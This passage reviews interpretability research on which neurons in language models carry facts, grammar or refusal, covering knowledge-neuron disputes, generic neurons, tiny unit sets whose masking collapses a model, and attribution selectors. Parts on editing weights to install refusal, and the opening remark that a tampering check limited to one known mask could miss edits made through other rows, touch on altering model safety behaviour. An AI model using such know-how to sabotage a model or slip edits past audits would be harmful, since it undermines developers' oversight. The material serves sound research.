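A mask that installs refusal is therefore evidence of one way to produce the behaviour, but calling it "the" mechanism requires more evidence. Eswar and colleagues claim that their masks are sufficient and that random rows in the same layers don't have the same effect, but not that the rows are necessary or unique. In a safety check, a developer who looked for tampering only in the rows of one known mask could miss an edit made through other rows.

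The same method can find different circuits, which are sets of connections that perform a task, on different runs. Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds. For the task of naming the right person, they used a method that learns a mask over the connections and set the circuit size to 1,000. On average, pairs of circuits differed in about 90 more connections when the researchers searched only for damage than when they searched for both damage and recovery. This suggests that part of the variation comes from arbitrary choices between replaceable connections.

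### The dispute over knowledge neurons

The best-known claim that a few neurons carry a concept concerns facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks in text. The version they used has 36,864 MLP neurons. For facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin", they scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

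score_i = h_i × ∫₀¹ P′(αh_i) dα

P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of the neuron's activation, P′ is its gradient, and α moves the activation from zero to its usual value. The integral simplifies to

score_i = P(h_i) − P(0)

Taken as written, the score is the fall in probability from silencing neuron i alone. It can therefore miss neurons that replace one another.

For each fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across several phrasings of the question, and found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. But they had adjusted the cutoff for each type of fact until the average was between two and five, so this number is mostly a result of the method and is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs.

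Silencing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Silencing a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The first group clearly influences the answer, but about 71% of the answer's original probability remains without it. Dai and colleagues also edited the output weights of neurons in the first group to replace one fact with another. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

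Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron associated with "this" and "that" and another associated with "these" and "those". Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of other plural words, such as "several". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often appears with plural nouns but doesn't require one. They argue that such neurons capture patterns in which words occur together, rather than knowledge.

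The edits rarely changed the model's decision. Niu and colleagues give accuracy before and after the edit for four grammar tests, and accuracy fell by at most 5.2 percentage points. They also cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts in two other models succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time.

The method's success on grammar doesn't rule out that neurons store facts, because a model could store both in the same way. The weak edits are better evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons stores a whole fact. But they don't show that the chosen neurons are irrelevant, because silencing two members of a larger group can have little effect, as with the "an" neurons.

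Later studies have looked for larger sets of neurons or for units other than neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) argues that facts can be spread across many neurons that each contribute a little, and proposes using SAE features instead. It reports that editing features erases private information more successfully than editing neurons, including when the question is rephrased.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for units that help with a whole type of fact, such as the chief executives of companies. In Llama-2-7B, they ranked the 835,584 outputs of the MLP weight matrices, which include neurons' gate and up values and entries of the MLP output. They then silenced between 10 and 50,000 of these units and tested the model on facts they had not used to choose the units. Silencing 50 units lowered accuracy on the constellations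 of stars from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% after they silenced 50,000.

They also tested whether the model lost facts because of the last units added to the mask or because of the whole mask. Across 12 types of fact, the model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 units silenced but incorrectly with the top 3,000 silenced. Silencing only the additional 2,000 units affected 25 of these answers. The model got the other 78 wrong only when both parts of the mask were silenced together. This result would be expected if the units can replace one another, but it could also occur if their effects add up and an answer changes only when its logit falls below a rival's. Either way, testing small parts of the mask separately would have made many of the units look unimportant.

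As the masks grew, accuracy on other types of fact stayed fairly stable up to about 3,000 or 10,000 units and then fell. Silencing 50,000 units chosen for the locations of company headquarters brought accuracy on all 12 types close to zero.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) challenges the idea that knowledge neurons store facts. It applies Dai and colleagues' method to one layer of a language model, using 20 prompts. Eight neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the correct answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Silencing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper proposes that these neurons push the model towards common function words, while attention supplies the fact.

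These results come from only 20 prompts and one layer, so they are limited evidence about other models. In BERT, Dai and colleagues found that facts of different types shared an average of only 0.09 knowledge neurons, so the knowledge neurons were not the same on every prompt. The evidence that attention supplies the facts is also weak, because silencing attention heads lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.4 points. Other heads, or MLP neurons in other layers, may have compensated for the silenced heads.

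## Neurons needed for almost every input

Generic neurons matter on most inputs, whatever the subject. Silencing one to weaken a model's French may also damage its English, arithmetic and code. Researchers can easily choose generic neurons by mistake, because a neuron that is important for everything is also important for the ability they are targeting.

### How generic neurons enter a mask

Let e_i(x) be the damage from silencing neuron i on prompt x. A selector that uses only target prompts ranks neurons by the average of e_i(x) over those prompts. This average has two parts:

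average on target prompts = (average on target prompts − average on other prompts) + average on other prompts

The part in brackets is specific to the target, and the last term is the neuron's general importance. Without other prompts, the selector can't separate the two. Suppose that silencing neuron F lowers the French score by 4 points and leaves other scores unchanged, while silencing neuron G lowers every score by 30 points. The selector will rank G far above F. Silencing G will then lower the French score sharply, but this isn't evidence that G is specific to French.

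A comparison with random neurons will not reveal the mistake. Shilov and colleagues removed 17 always-on neurons from their groups in Llama-3.1-8B. A mask of 100 neurons drawn at random from the whole model has only about a 0.4% chance of containing any of them, so nearly every random mask will look harmless compared with a mask that contains one.

The word "universal" can be confusing because papers use it in two senses. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) applies it to neurons that recur in GPT-2 models trained from five different random starting points. Such a neuron may still respond only to a narrow pattern. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) use it for neurons that are active regardless of what the prompt contains, which is closer to "generic".

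### Known kinds of generic neuron

Always-on neurons are the simplest kind to identify because they are defined only by how often they are among the most influential in their layer. Arora and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand from their work on state capitals, which used the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Three of those 12 are also among the four always-on neurons in the layers of the "an" group. The overlap suggests that at least some always-on neurons are a stable property of the model and do not depend on one selection method.

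The label does not explain what these neurons do. It may also exaggerate their importance, because neurons are ranked within each layer. In a layer that contributes little to the prediction, a neuron could rank highly on most prompts and still have only a small effect.

Other neurons adjust the prediction without supplying its content. Shilov and colleagues credit Stolfo and colleagues (2024) with finding neurons that regulate the model's confidence and its preference for frequent tokens. A change in confidence can look like a loss of knowledge. Suppose a model is choosing between two words with logits of 2 and 0, which give the first word a probability of 88%. If silencing a neuron halves both logits, that probability falls to 73%, but the first word remains the top choice. Negative log-likelihood rises if the first word is correct, but accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays the same.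 A researcher who measures French with negative log-likelihood and side effects with accuracy could therefore mistake a general loss of confidence for damage to French.

A neuron that affects the model's preference for frequent tokens can be misleading in a similar way. If silencing it makes common words more likely everywhere, the damage will be greatest on text with many rare words, such as a chemistry paper, even if the neuron has no particular connection to chemistry.

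Some neurons lower the probability of a particular word. Shilov and colleagues describe two neurons in layer 29 that suppress "fraction" and related words. Silencing them raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%. Such neurons matter in many subjects, but only where the suppressed word would otherwise be likely. If masking them made a model write "fraction" in the middle of arithmetic answers, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the mask had removed the model's ability to calculate.

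Suppression appears to be common. Shilov and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 Terra to classify 5,281 of their groups, and it put 19.5% of them in this category. The groups in this category were mostly in the last layers. The researchers caution that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

### Models that collapse when a few units are masked

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal would make a language model fail completely. Their search has two stages:

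1. They convert a 30-token passage from Wikipedia into the vectors that enter the model, then make 100 copies with random noise added. Each unit's score is the average absolute difference between its activation on the original and on the noisy copies.
2. They set the highest-scoring units to zero, adding one at a time, until the model's perplexity on the passage is at least ten times its original value.

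They ran the search on 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The number of units needed ranged from 3 to 45. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for five of the models.

| Model | Units masked | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5 | 10.88 | 1,480,000 |
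| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, which is about 128,000 for Llama 3. The masked Llama models in the table had much higher perplexities, so they assigned extremely low probabilities to the correct tokens. Three of the largest models also scored zero on seven benchmarks. Some of these tests were lenient, and one of the two mathematics tests only checked whether the response looked like structured reasoning, so the models that scored zero had stopped producing usable text. When asked for the capital of France, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct returned a string of backslashes.

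In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues' search masked 1,000 units without finding a set that raised perplexity a hundredfold. The claim that masking a tiny set of units can destroy a model therefore doesn't apply equally to all 21 models.

Most of the critical units appear to be entries of the MLP's output rather than neurons in the sense of one entry of h. The very small shares that Qin and colleagues report are harder to interpret than the counts in the table, because their figures imply about 226 million units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, more than 160 times its number of weight rows.

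The search also shows that a selection method can choose the same units for different targets. In a distilled 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it found the same three units with 16 inputs that varied in language and type of text. Someone looking for "French neurons" with a French passage would have chosen the same units as someone looking for "Chinese neurons" with a Chinese passage.

### Testing every subset of four critical units

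Qin and colleagues found four critical units in each of two small Llama models and measured perplexity after masking every combination of them.

| Critical units masked | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

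Masking any three of the four units in the 1B model raised perplexity by less than 40%, but masking all four destroyed the model's performance. Any one of the units was therefore enough to keep the model working, which suggests that they can replace one another. Qin and colleagues instead propose that the units form a tightly coupled circuit, in which each depends on the others, but in that case masking a single unit should have done most of the damage.

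In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, masking the seven critical units raised perplexity from about 5.5 to 3.9 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. Later layers may therefore depend more on the size of these units' activations than on their sign. Qin and colleagues argue that the units are not merely outliers in scale, because masking them causes the same collapse at three levels of numerical precision. This makes rounding errors an unlikely cause, but it doesn't rule out that the units normally have extremely large values. Their search also favours such units, because it compares raw changes in activation without adjusting for each unit's usual range.

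### The same effect in models that describe images

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models that take both images and text. They ranked units while the models described pictures of ten kinds of object, including dogs, cars and cups. They then masked more and more units until perplexity jumped at least tenfold and the descriptions stopped matching the pictures.

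Masking four units in the output of W_down, or five in the output of W_gate, caused LLaVA-1.5-7B to collapse. The same units caused collapse for all ten kinds of object. For pictures of dogs, masking the five gate units raised perplexity from 2.2 to 8,820, and the model produced no text. Zeroing the output of a gate row silences one neuron, so these five units are neurons in the strict sense, three in layer 1 and two in layer 30.

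Qin and colleagues found no comparable collapse from gate or up units in the three small language models they tested. The two studies used different models and different scores, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

For the second model, InstructBLIP, Lu and colleagues had to mask between 1,000 and 14,400 units, depending on the object and the part of the MLP. They conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust than LLaVA, but they also ranked the units differently in the two models. For LLaVA they used the size of each unit's activation alone, and for InstructBLIP they multiplied this by the gradient. Units that can replace one another may have small gradients, so the second ranking may have missed a much smaller critical set. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't guaranteed to find the smallest set.

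### Mask size does not predict damage

Qin and colleagues compared masks of different sizes in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by masking different kinds of unit and measuring perplexity on the same text. Without a mask, perplexity was 17.9.

| Units masked | Number | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The critical units | 4 | 1,585,571 |
| Highest-scoring gate or up units | 10 | 74 |
| Highest-scoring gate or up units | 1,000 | 307 |
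| Random up units | 10 | 17.9 |
| Random up units | 100 | 18.3 |
| Random up units | 1,000 | 113 |
| Highest-scoring attention units | 1,000 | 24 |

Ten well-chosen gate or up units did far more damage than 100 random ones. Masking 1,000 random units gave an average of 113, but results varied widely between draws, with a standard deviation of 191, possibly because larger random masks sometimes include a few very important neurons.

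Masking the top 1,000 gate and up units raised perplexity 17-fold in this model and 37-fold in the 3B model. Both increases exceed the tenfold threshold that Qin and colleagues used to define a critical set, although they call the damage mild.

The mismatch between mask size and damage is even larger in the image models. Masking 17,500 units in LLaVA's vision encoder, the part that processes the picture, raised perplexity for pictures of dogs only from 2.2 to 7.3. The descriptions no longer matched the pictures, but perplexity was still far lower than with five gate units masked. A claim like "we changed only 0.01% of neurons" is therefore weak evidence that an intervention is safe, because a small mask limits side effects only if it leaves out the neurons that everything else depends on.

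### Contrasting matched prompts

One way to keep generic neurons out of a mask is to compare target prompts with prompts that differ only in the target. Arora and colleagues did this for subject–verb agreement with pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Let h_i be a neuron's activation on the first prompt and h′_i its activation on the second. Their paired and unpaired scores are

paired score = (h_i − h′_i) × gradient

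unpaired score = h_i × gradient

Suppose a generic neuron has an activation of 6 on both prompts, while an agreement neuron has 1 on the plural prompt and −1 on the singular one. If both gradients are 0.5, the scores are as follows.

| Neuron | Unpaired score | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3 | 0 |
| Agreement | 0.5 | 1 |

The contrast reverses the ranking because it cancels out everything the two prompts share. Without the contrast, the generic neuron ranks first. Arora and colleagues used the unpaired score for the questions about state capitals, where they excluded the 12 neurons by hand.

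The result depends on how closely the prompts match. Comparing English medical articles with English legal articles should remove many of the neurons for English grammar. Comparing the same medical articles with French recipes would leave in neurons for English, formal writing and medicine, with no way to tell them apart.

Even a good contrast can select a generic neuron. A neuron whose activation averages 6 on the target prompts and 5 on the others has a difference of 1, which may be enough to put it in the mask. Silencing it then removes the whole activation, not just the difference. Dividing the difference by the neuron's usual variation, as Zheng and colleagues did for personality traits, makes chance differences less likely to matter. Silencing the selected neurons can still disrupt other inputs, because a neuron with a small but reliable difference can be important for almost every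 input.

### Correcting for how often neurons appear

Shilov and colleagues used a different correction for their graph, because two generic neurons often appear on the same prompts simply by being common. They connected two neurons only if the number of prompts on which both appeared was at least eight standard deviations above the expected number.

The calculation is easiest to follow if each prompt is treated as an independent draw. If neurons a and b appear on shares p_a and p_b of N prompts, then

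expected count = N × p_a × p_b

z = (observed count − expected count) / standard deviation of the count

If two neurons each appear on 30% of ten million prompts, they should appear together on 900,000 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 905. An observed count of 905,000 gives a z of about 5.5, which is below the threshold of 8, so the pair is left out of the graph. If two neurons each appear on only 1,000 prompts, the expected count is 0.1, and appearing together five times gives a z of about 15. This pair stays in the graph, although the first pair appeared together far more often.

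This correction is weak for very common neurons. With so many prompts, a joint count only 1% above the expected 900,000 gives a z of about 10. Two generic neurons with a slight association would therefore still pass, which may be one reason to remove such neurons separately.

### Excluding neurons that rank highly everywhere

The most direct remedy is to run the model on varied prompts and exclude any neuron that ranks highly on a fixed share of them. Shilov and colleagues did this after dividing their graph into groups. Herring and colleagues excluded such neurons from every mask, but used a different measure and cut-off.

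| | Shilov and colleagues | Herring and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Influence on the model's top prediction | Activation |
| A neuron ranks highly if it is in | The top five in its layer | The top 0.1% of MLP activations |
| Share of prompts needed for exclusion | More than 20% | At least 80% |
| Neurons excluded | 17 | Not reported |

The two rankings measure different things. If they were the same, the 20% cut-off would exclude more neurons, including those that rank highly on half of all prompts. But a neuron with moderate activation and a strong effect on every prediction would fail the 20% test and pass the 80% test. The opposite would happen for a neuron that is always very active but has little effect on the output.

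The choice of prompts also affects which neurons look generic. A quarter of Shilov and colleagues' main collection is mathematical text, so a neuron that was influential on nearly all of this text and on nothing else could exceed 20% and count as always on, even though it is specific to mathematics. The 80% cut-off would avoid this mistake, but neurons specific to English could still look generic if nearly all the prompts were in English. The prompts must therefore vary in whatever defines the target, so a filter for language neurons needs prompts in many languages.

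### The cost of filtering

A generic neuron can still contribute to the target behaviour. Suppose that the specific neurons in a mask lower the target score by 60 points and scores elsewhere by 2, and that one generic neuron lowers both by a further 20. Excluding the generic neuron raises the ratio of on-target to off-target damage from 3.6 to 30, but reduces the effect on the target by a quarter. This is acceptable for someone studying which neurons are particular to a behaviour, but someone trying to remove a dangerous ability may find that too much of it remains.

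Contrasts have a similar drawback. In the pairs for subject–verb agreement, a neuron that helps the model predict that a verb comes next may have the same activation on both prompts. It would then score zero, even if the model couldn't produce the right verb form without it.

Neither Shilov and colleagues nor Herring and colleagues report how much their filters reduce coverage. The sufficiency test of the six "an" neurons, for example, kept four always-on neurons active, so it does not show how well the six would do alone. Researchers could measure the reduction by running each intervention with and without the excluded neurons and reporting the on-target and off-target drops for both.

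For some targets, a frequency filter could remove the neurons a researcher needs. For example, to make a model less overconfident, a researcher would naturally intervene on the neurons that regulate confidence on every subject.

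## Choosing which neurons to include

Filtering out generic neurons still leaves hundreds of thousands of candidates in a model such as Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers then either score every neuron and keep the highest-scoring ones, or train a mask over the neurons directly. Both approaches can favour neurons for reasons other than their effect on the target.

### Four common scores

Let y be the output of interest, such as the logit of the correct word, and h_i the activation of neuron i.

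Difference in mean activation:

score_i = average h_i on target prompts − average h_i on other prompts

Activation times gradient:

score_i = h_i × ∂y/∂h_i

Integrated gradients (IG):

score_i = h_i × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂h_i at activations αh) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the activations grow together from zero to their usual values. Dai and colleagues' version for knowledge neurons changed one neuron at a time.

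Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in its basic form:

R_j = Σ_k R_k × h_j w_jk / (Σ_i h_i w_ik)

R_k is the relevance of unit k in the next layer, and w_jk is the weight from unit j to unit k. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. The calculation starts at the output, where the relevance is y, and works backwards.

A small example shows how the scores differ. Suppose

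y = min(1, A + B) + G

Neurons A and B can replace each other, because either one alone brings the first term to 1. G is generic and equals 2 on all prompts. A fourth neuron, D, responds to the target but has no effect on y. On target prompts, A = B = 1 and D = 3, and on other prompts A, B and D are all zero.

| Score on target prompts | A | B | D | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean activation | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
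| Activation times gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| IG or LRP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| IG or LRP, minus the score on other prompts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in y from silencing this neuron alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The difference in mean activation ranks D first, although the output doesn't depend on it. Activation times gradient misses the replaceable neurons A and B. IG and LRP find both but rank the generic neuron above them. Only the contrast between target and other prompts selects just A and B.

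IG and LRP have weaknesses that don't appear in this example. IG's results depend on where its path starts. A path that starts at zero credits a neuron with its whole activation, even if that activation is the same on every input, and it passes through combinations of values that real text may never produce. LRP becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 1.01 and −1 to a unit, the total is 0.01, so they receive 101 and −100 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions of LRP modify the rule to limit this.

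### An audit of seven selectors

Eswar and colleagues tested whether selectors can tell which parts of a model it needs. They put all the weight rows of the attention and MLP blocks into one ranking. The seven selectors were:

- random scores
- magnitude, the average absolute weight in a row
- Wanda, a pruning score that multiplies each absolute weight by the typical size of its input and adds up the results
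- mean activation, the average absolute output of a row
- IG, with 16 steps along the path
- LRP, in a version adapted to attention
- a consensus score, the average of a row's ranks under IG and LRP

The five base models were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. For each selector that needed data, the researchers calculated scores on 128 passages from Wikipedia. They then zeroed the lowest-scoring rows in steps of 5%, up to 90%, and measured perplexity on other passages. They repeated the test starting with the highest-scoring rows. A good selector should give low perplexity in the first test and high perplexity in the second.

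The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of rows zeroed. The unedited model has a perplexity of 10.6. The last column is the Spearman correlation between the ranking from 8 passages and the ranking from all 128, where 1 means the same order.

| Selector | Perplexity, lowest-scoring rows zeroed | Perplexity, highest-scoring rows zeroed | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | – |
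| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | – |
| Wanda | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| IG | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
| Consensus | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

Mean activation gives almost the same ranking with 8 passages as with 128, yet zeroing the rows it ranks lowest raises perplexity to 139,874, slightly worse than giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability. LRP has the least stable ranking of the five selectors that use data, but its lowest-scoring rows are far safer to remove. A selector can therefore rank rows consistently without measuring their importance.

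In this audit, the ranking by mean activation had a correlation of −0.44 with the ranking by importance, as measured by integrated gradients (IG), so rows with small outputs tended to have high IG scores. A small output can still have a large effect if later layers multiply it by large weights.

The column for the highest-scoring rows is little help in identifying the best selector, because every mask in it, including the random one, wrecks the model. This also affects the audit's summary measure, the "validity gap", which is the perplexity for the highest-scoring rows minus the perplexity for the lowest-scoring ones. Mean activation ranks essential rows as dispensable, yet its gap of 790,875 makes it look successful.

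Zeroing 30% of rows does considerable damage even with the best selectors. The consensus mask lowers average accuracy on eight tests from 67.1% to 39.2%, while a random mask lowers it to 31.6%. IG keeps accuracy at 58.4% when only 10% of rows are zeroed.

Attribution methods such as IG and LRP did not outperform mean activation at every mask size. In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest mean activation left perplexity at 19.0 and accuracy at 69.2%, both unchanged. Zeroing the same number of rows chosen by IG raised perplexity to 57.1. The rows with the lowest mean activation may produce almost no output, which that measure would detect well. But zeroing 15% of rows by mean activation raised perplexity to 680, so good results at 10% do not show that the ranking is safe to use for larger masks.

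### The right layers or the right rows

A selector can do well in this audit by taking rows from layers that tolerate damage, even if it chooses badly within those layers. Eswar and colleagues checked for this with layer-matched random masks. The table gives perplexity after zeroing the lowest-scoring 30% of rows.

| Model and selector | Selector's rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IG | 98 | 1,301 |
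| Llama-3.1-8B, LRP | 830 | 459 |
| Qwen3-8B, IG | 229 | 3,239 |
| Qwen3-8B, LRP | 724 | 649 |

IG chooses rows well within layers, since random rows at the same depths raise perplexity to 13 or 14 times the level with IG's rows. LRP shows no such advantage in either model. On Llama-3.1-8B, matching LRP's distribution across layers is enough to lower the perplexity from random rows from 762,286 to 459, and LRP's own rows give a higher perplexity than that. Random masks can vary a lot between draws, so LRP may not actually be worse than chance within a layer.

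The researchers compare these controls with the consensus mask's 66.1 and conclude that the choice of layers does not explain the mask's success. This is fair for the consensus mask and IG, but most of LRP's advantage over an ordinary random mask comes from the choice of layers.

LRP did much better when the target was refusal. On requests for adult content, its mask made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 49.8% of the time, compared with 4.3% when layer-matched random rows were zeroed instead. The figures were 76.8% and 0.3% for medical requests, and 56.0% and 0.5% for legal requests. The medical and legal masks zero 10% of all rows, so the random versions may have left the model unable to write a refusal. Zeroing random rows can also reduce refusal when the mask is smaller. On hate requests, the unedited model refused 48.8% of the time, compared with 27% with random rows zeroed. Researchers should therefore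 report the unedited model's result next to the control, because the control alone can make a mask's effect look larger than it is.

### Combining two selectors

A strict intersection keeps only the rows that both IG and LRP rank in their lowest 30%. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing these rows raised perplexity only from 10.6 to 10.7, compared with 66.1 for the consensus mask.

An intersection helps when the two selectors make different mistakes. Suppose each selector wrongly ranks 5% of the essential rows as dispensable and correctly identifies 80% of the dispensable rows. If their mistakes are independent, the intersection includes 0.25% of the essential rows (0.05 × 0.05) and 64% of the dispensable ones (0.8 × 0.8). Compared with either selector alone, it includes one-twentieth as many essential rows and loses a fifth of the coverage. The benefit is smaller if both selectors tend to misjudge the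 same rows.

The intersection mask is also smaller. About 66% of the rows in the consensus mask are in the lowest 30% of both lists, so the intersection contains about 20% of all rows. Removing 20% of rows with a consensus mask gives a perplexity of 30.0, so over half of the apparent improvement from 66.1 to 10.7 comes from removing fewer rows.

The remaining improvement is hard to explain. The published overlaps imply that the intersection contains every row in the much smaller 5% consensus mask, but zeroing that mask gave a perplexity of 12.6. Zeroing the additional rows would have had to undo some of the damage. This is possible, because the effects of zeroing rows are not always additive, but the intersection may also have contained fewer rows than the overlaps suggest. The experiment needs to be repeated with the mask size stated.

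Another control suggests that agreement does not fully explain the consensus's success. Eswar and colleagues removed the information from IG by shuffling its ranks before averaging them with LRP's. Perplexity was 119, far better than LRP's 830 and close to the 98 of IG alone. One possible reason is that LRP ranks a few essential rows very low, and random ranks push many of them out of the mask.

They also tried rows that only one of the selectors ranked in its lowest 30%, and obtained perplexities of about 28. They conclude that disagreement between selectors is more informative than consensus. But these masks should contain only about 10% of all rows, and a consensus mask of that size did better, with a perplexity of 16.2.

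For a specific behaviour, an intersection may discard most of the neurons that matter, because each list may hold a different part of what produces the behaviour. The top 1% of rows for refusal under IG and under LRP were largely disjoint, so their intersection would contain only about 0.1% of all rows. Someone who wants to remove a redundant behaviour may do better with the union, which is more likely to include all the neurons that would take over when others are removed, though this will also cause more side effects.

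### Penalising general importance

Selectors can include side effects in the score itself. To install refusal, Eswar and colleagues first measured how far the model favoured words that open a refusal over words that open a helpful reply. They used IG or LRP to find the rows that pushed it towards the helpful reply, both on harmful requests and on similar harmless ones. They then converted each row's importance to a percentile rank within its layer and calculated

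C_i = rank on harmful requests − rank on harmless requests

S_i = C_i − λ × rank for predicting ordinary text

The mask contains the rows with the highest S_i. Suppose λ is 0.5 and compare two rows:

| Row | Harmful | Harmless | C_i | Ordinary text | S_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Row 1 is more closely linked to harmful requests, but it is also important for ordinary text, so row 2 ranks higher. Raising λ protects the model's general ability but leaves out rows with a strong effect on the target.

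A mask based on mean activation was meant to increase refusal of hate requests but lowered it from 48.8% to 12.4%. This is weak evidence against activation scores in general, because the researchers did not subtract activation on harmless requests. The methods compared therefore differ both in the kind of score and in whether they use a contrast. The difference in mean activation, which Zheng and colleagues used for personality traits, would have been a fairer comparison.

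### Learned masks

Scores judge neurons one at a time, whereas a learned mask judges the whole set together. De Cao and colleagues trained masks to switch a verb between singular and plural in their LSTM. For each sentence, they took the verb form that the model preferred and the alternative, and solved

minimise Σ p(preferred form) / p(alternative form)

subject to: number of ones in m ≤ a chosen limit

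Both probabilities come from the model with the intervention in place, and the intervention succeeds when their ratio falls below 1. A mask of zeros and ones provides no gradient for training, so the researchers drew each entry from a distribution that often returns exactly 0 or 1 but also allows values in between, and adjusted the distribution during training. They also penalized KL divergence between the model's original and changed predictions at other positions.

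Changing an average of 5 of the 1,300 units at the subject of the sentence switched the verb in 88.8% of cases, while changing an average of 3.3 units at every position switched it in 99.3%. The table shows how the penalty affected the result.

| Positions changed | Penalty | Success | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject only | No | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| Subject only | Yes | 88.8% | 0.032 |
| Every position | No | 99.8% | 0.208 |
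| Every position | Yes | 99.3% | 0.075 |

The penalty removed nearly two thirds of the disturbance from the broader intervention and lowered its success rate by only half a percentage point. It made little difference to the narrower intervention, which already had few side effects.

A learned mask may not be unique. Across 25 runs, three units appeared in every mask, but three others appeared in only 32%, 44% and 56%. Learned replacement values also make the masks harder to interpret. For two of the units, the learned value was −1.00, the most extreme value an LSTM unit can take. Forcing a unit to an extreme can change the verb's form even if the unit doesn't normally determine it.

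Elhelo and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the selected neurons and attention heads to zero. Each of their masks targets one fact in one question format. Let f* and t* be the target fact and format, p(f, t) the normal probability of the correct answer, and p_m(f, t) the probability with the selected components silenced. The objective has four parts:

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + β × share of components selected

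necessity = (p_m(f*, t*) − chance)²

specificity = average over other facts f of (p_m(f, t*) − p(f, t*))² + sum over other formats t of (p_m(f*, t) − p(f*, t))²

The necessity term pushes the target answer down to chance, which is 0 for open questions and 0.25 for questions with four options. The specificity term penalises any change, up or down, on other facts in the same format and on the same fact in other formats. For sufficiency, the researchers replace the subject of the question with a placeholder, such as a row of x's in place of "France". They then restore the original activations of only the selected components and penalise the mask if the correct answer does not return. A second specificity term penalises masks that also restore other answers.

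In the earlier OLMo-2-7B results, a mask for a fact in one format had little effect on the same fact in another. In the larger Gemma-2-27B, masks lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 10% to 93% and changed accuracy on other facts and formats by at most 2%. A mask that lowers accuracy by only 10% leaves most of its target intact. The specificity penalty can cause such a small drop by preventing the mask from using components that several formats share.

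The researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and prevented later masks from reusing earlier components. When they dropped this rule, the masks still overlapped little. The average Jaccard index between the neurons for the same fact in two formats was about 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. So the rule does not explain the separation between formats, although the formats share a small core of neurons.

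The specificity penalty may make the formats look more separate than they are. It favors masks that spare the other formats, so the experiment shows that such masks exist, but a mask trained without the penalty might damage several formats at once. The researchers tested each mask on new wordings and on facts not used in training, but they used the same formats that the penalty protected.

Asking the model to reason step by step before it answers is a harder test, because the masks were not trained to preserve this way of answering. Elhelo and colleagues tried it in Gemma-2-9B on facts about the countries of landmarks. For each fact and format, they used the most damaging mask from another format. Accuracy on direct answers fell by at most 8%, but accuracy after reasoning fell by 11% to 31%. A format's own mask lowered direct accuracy by 20% to 72% but accuracy after reasoning by only 12%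 to 30%, so reasoning also recovered much of the targeted knowledge. The masks were therefore less specific and less complete than they appeared from direct questions.

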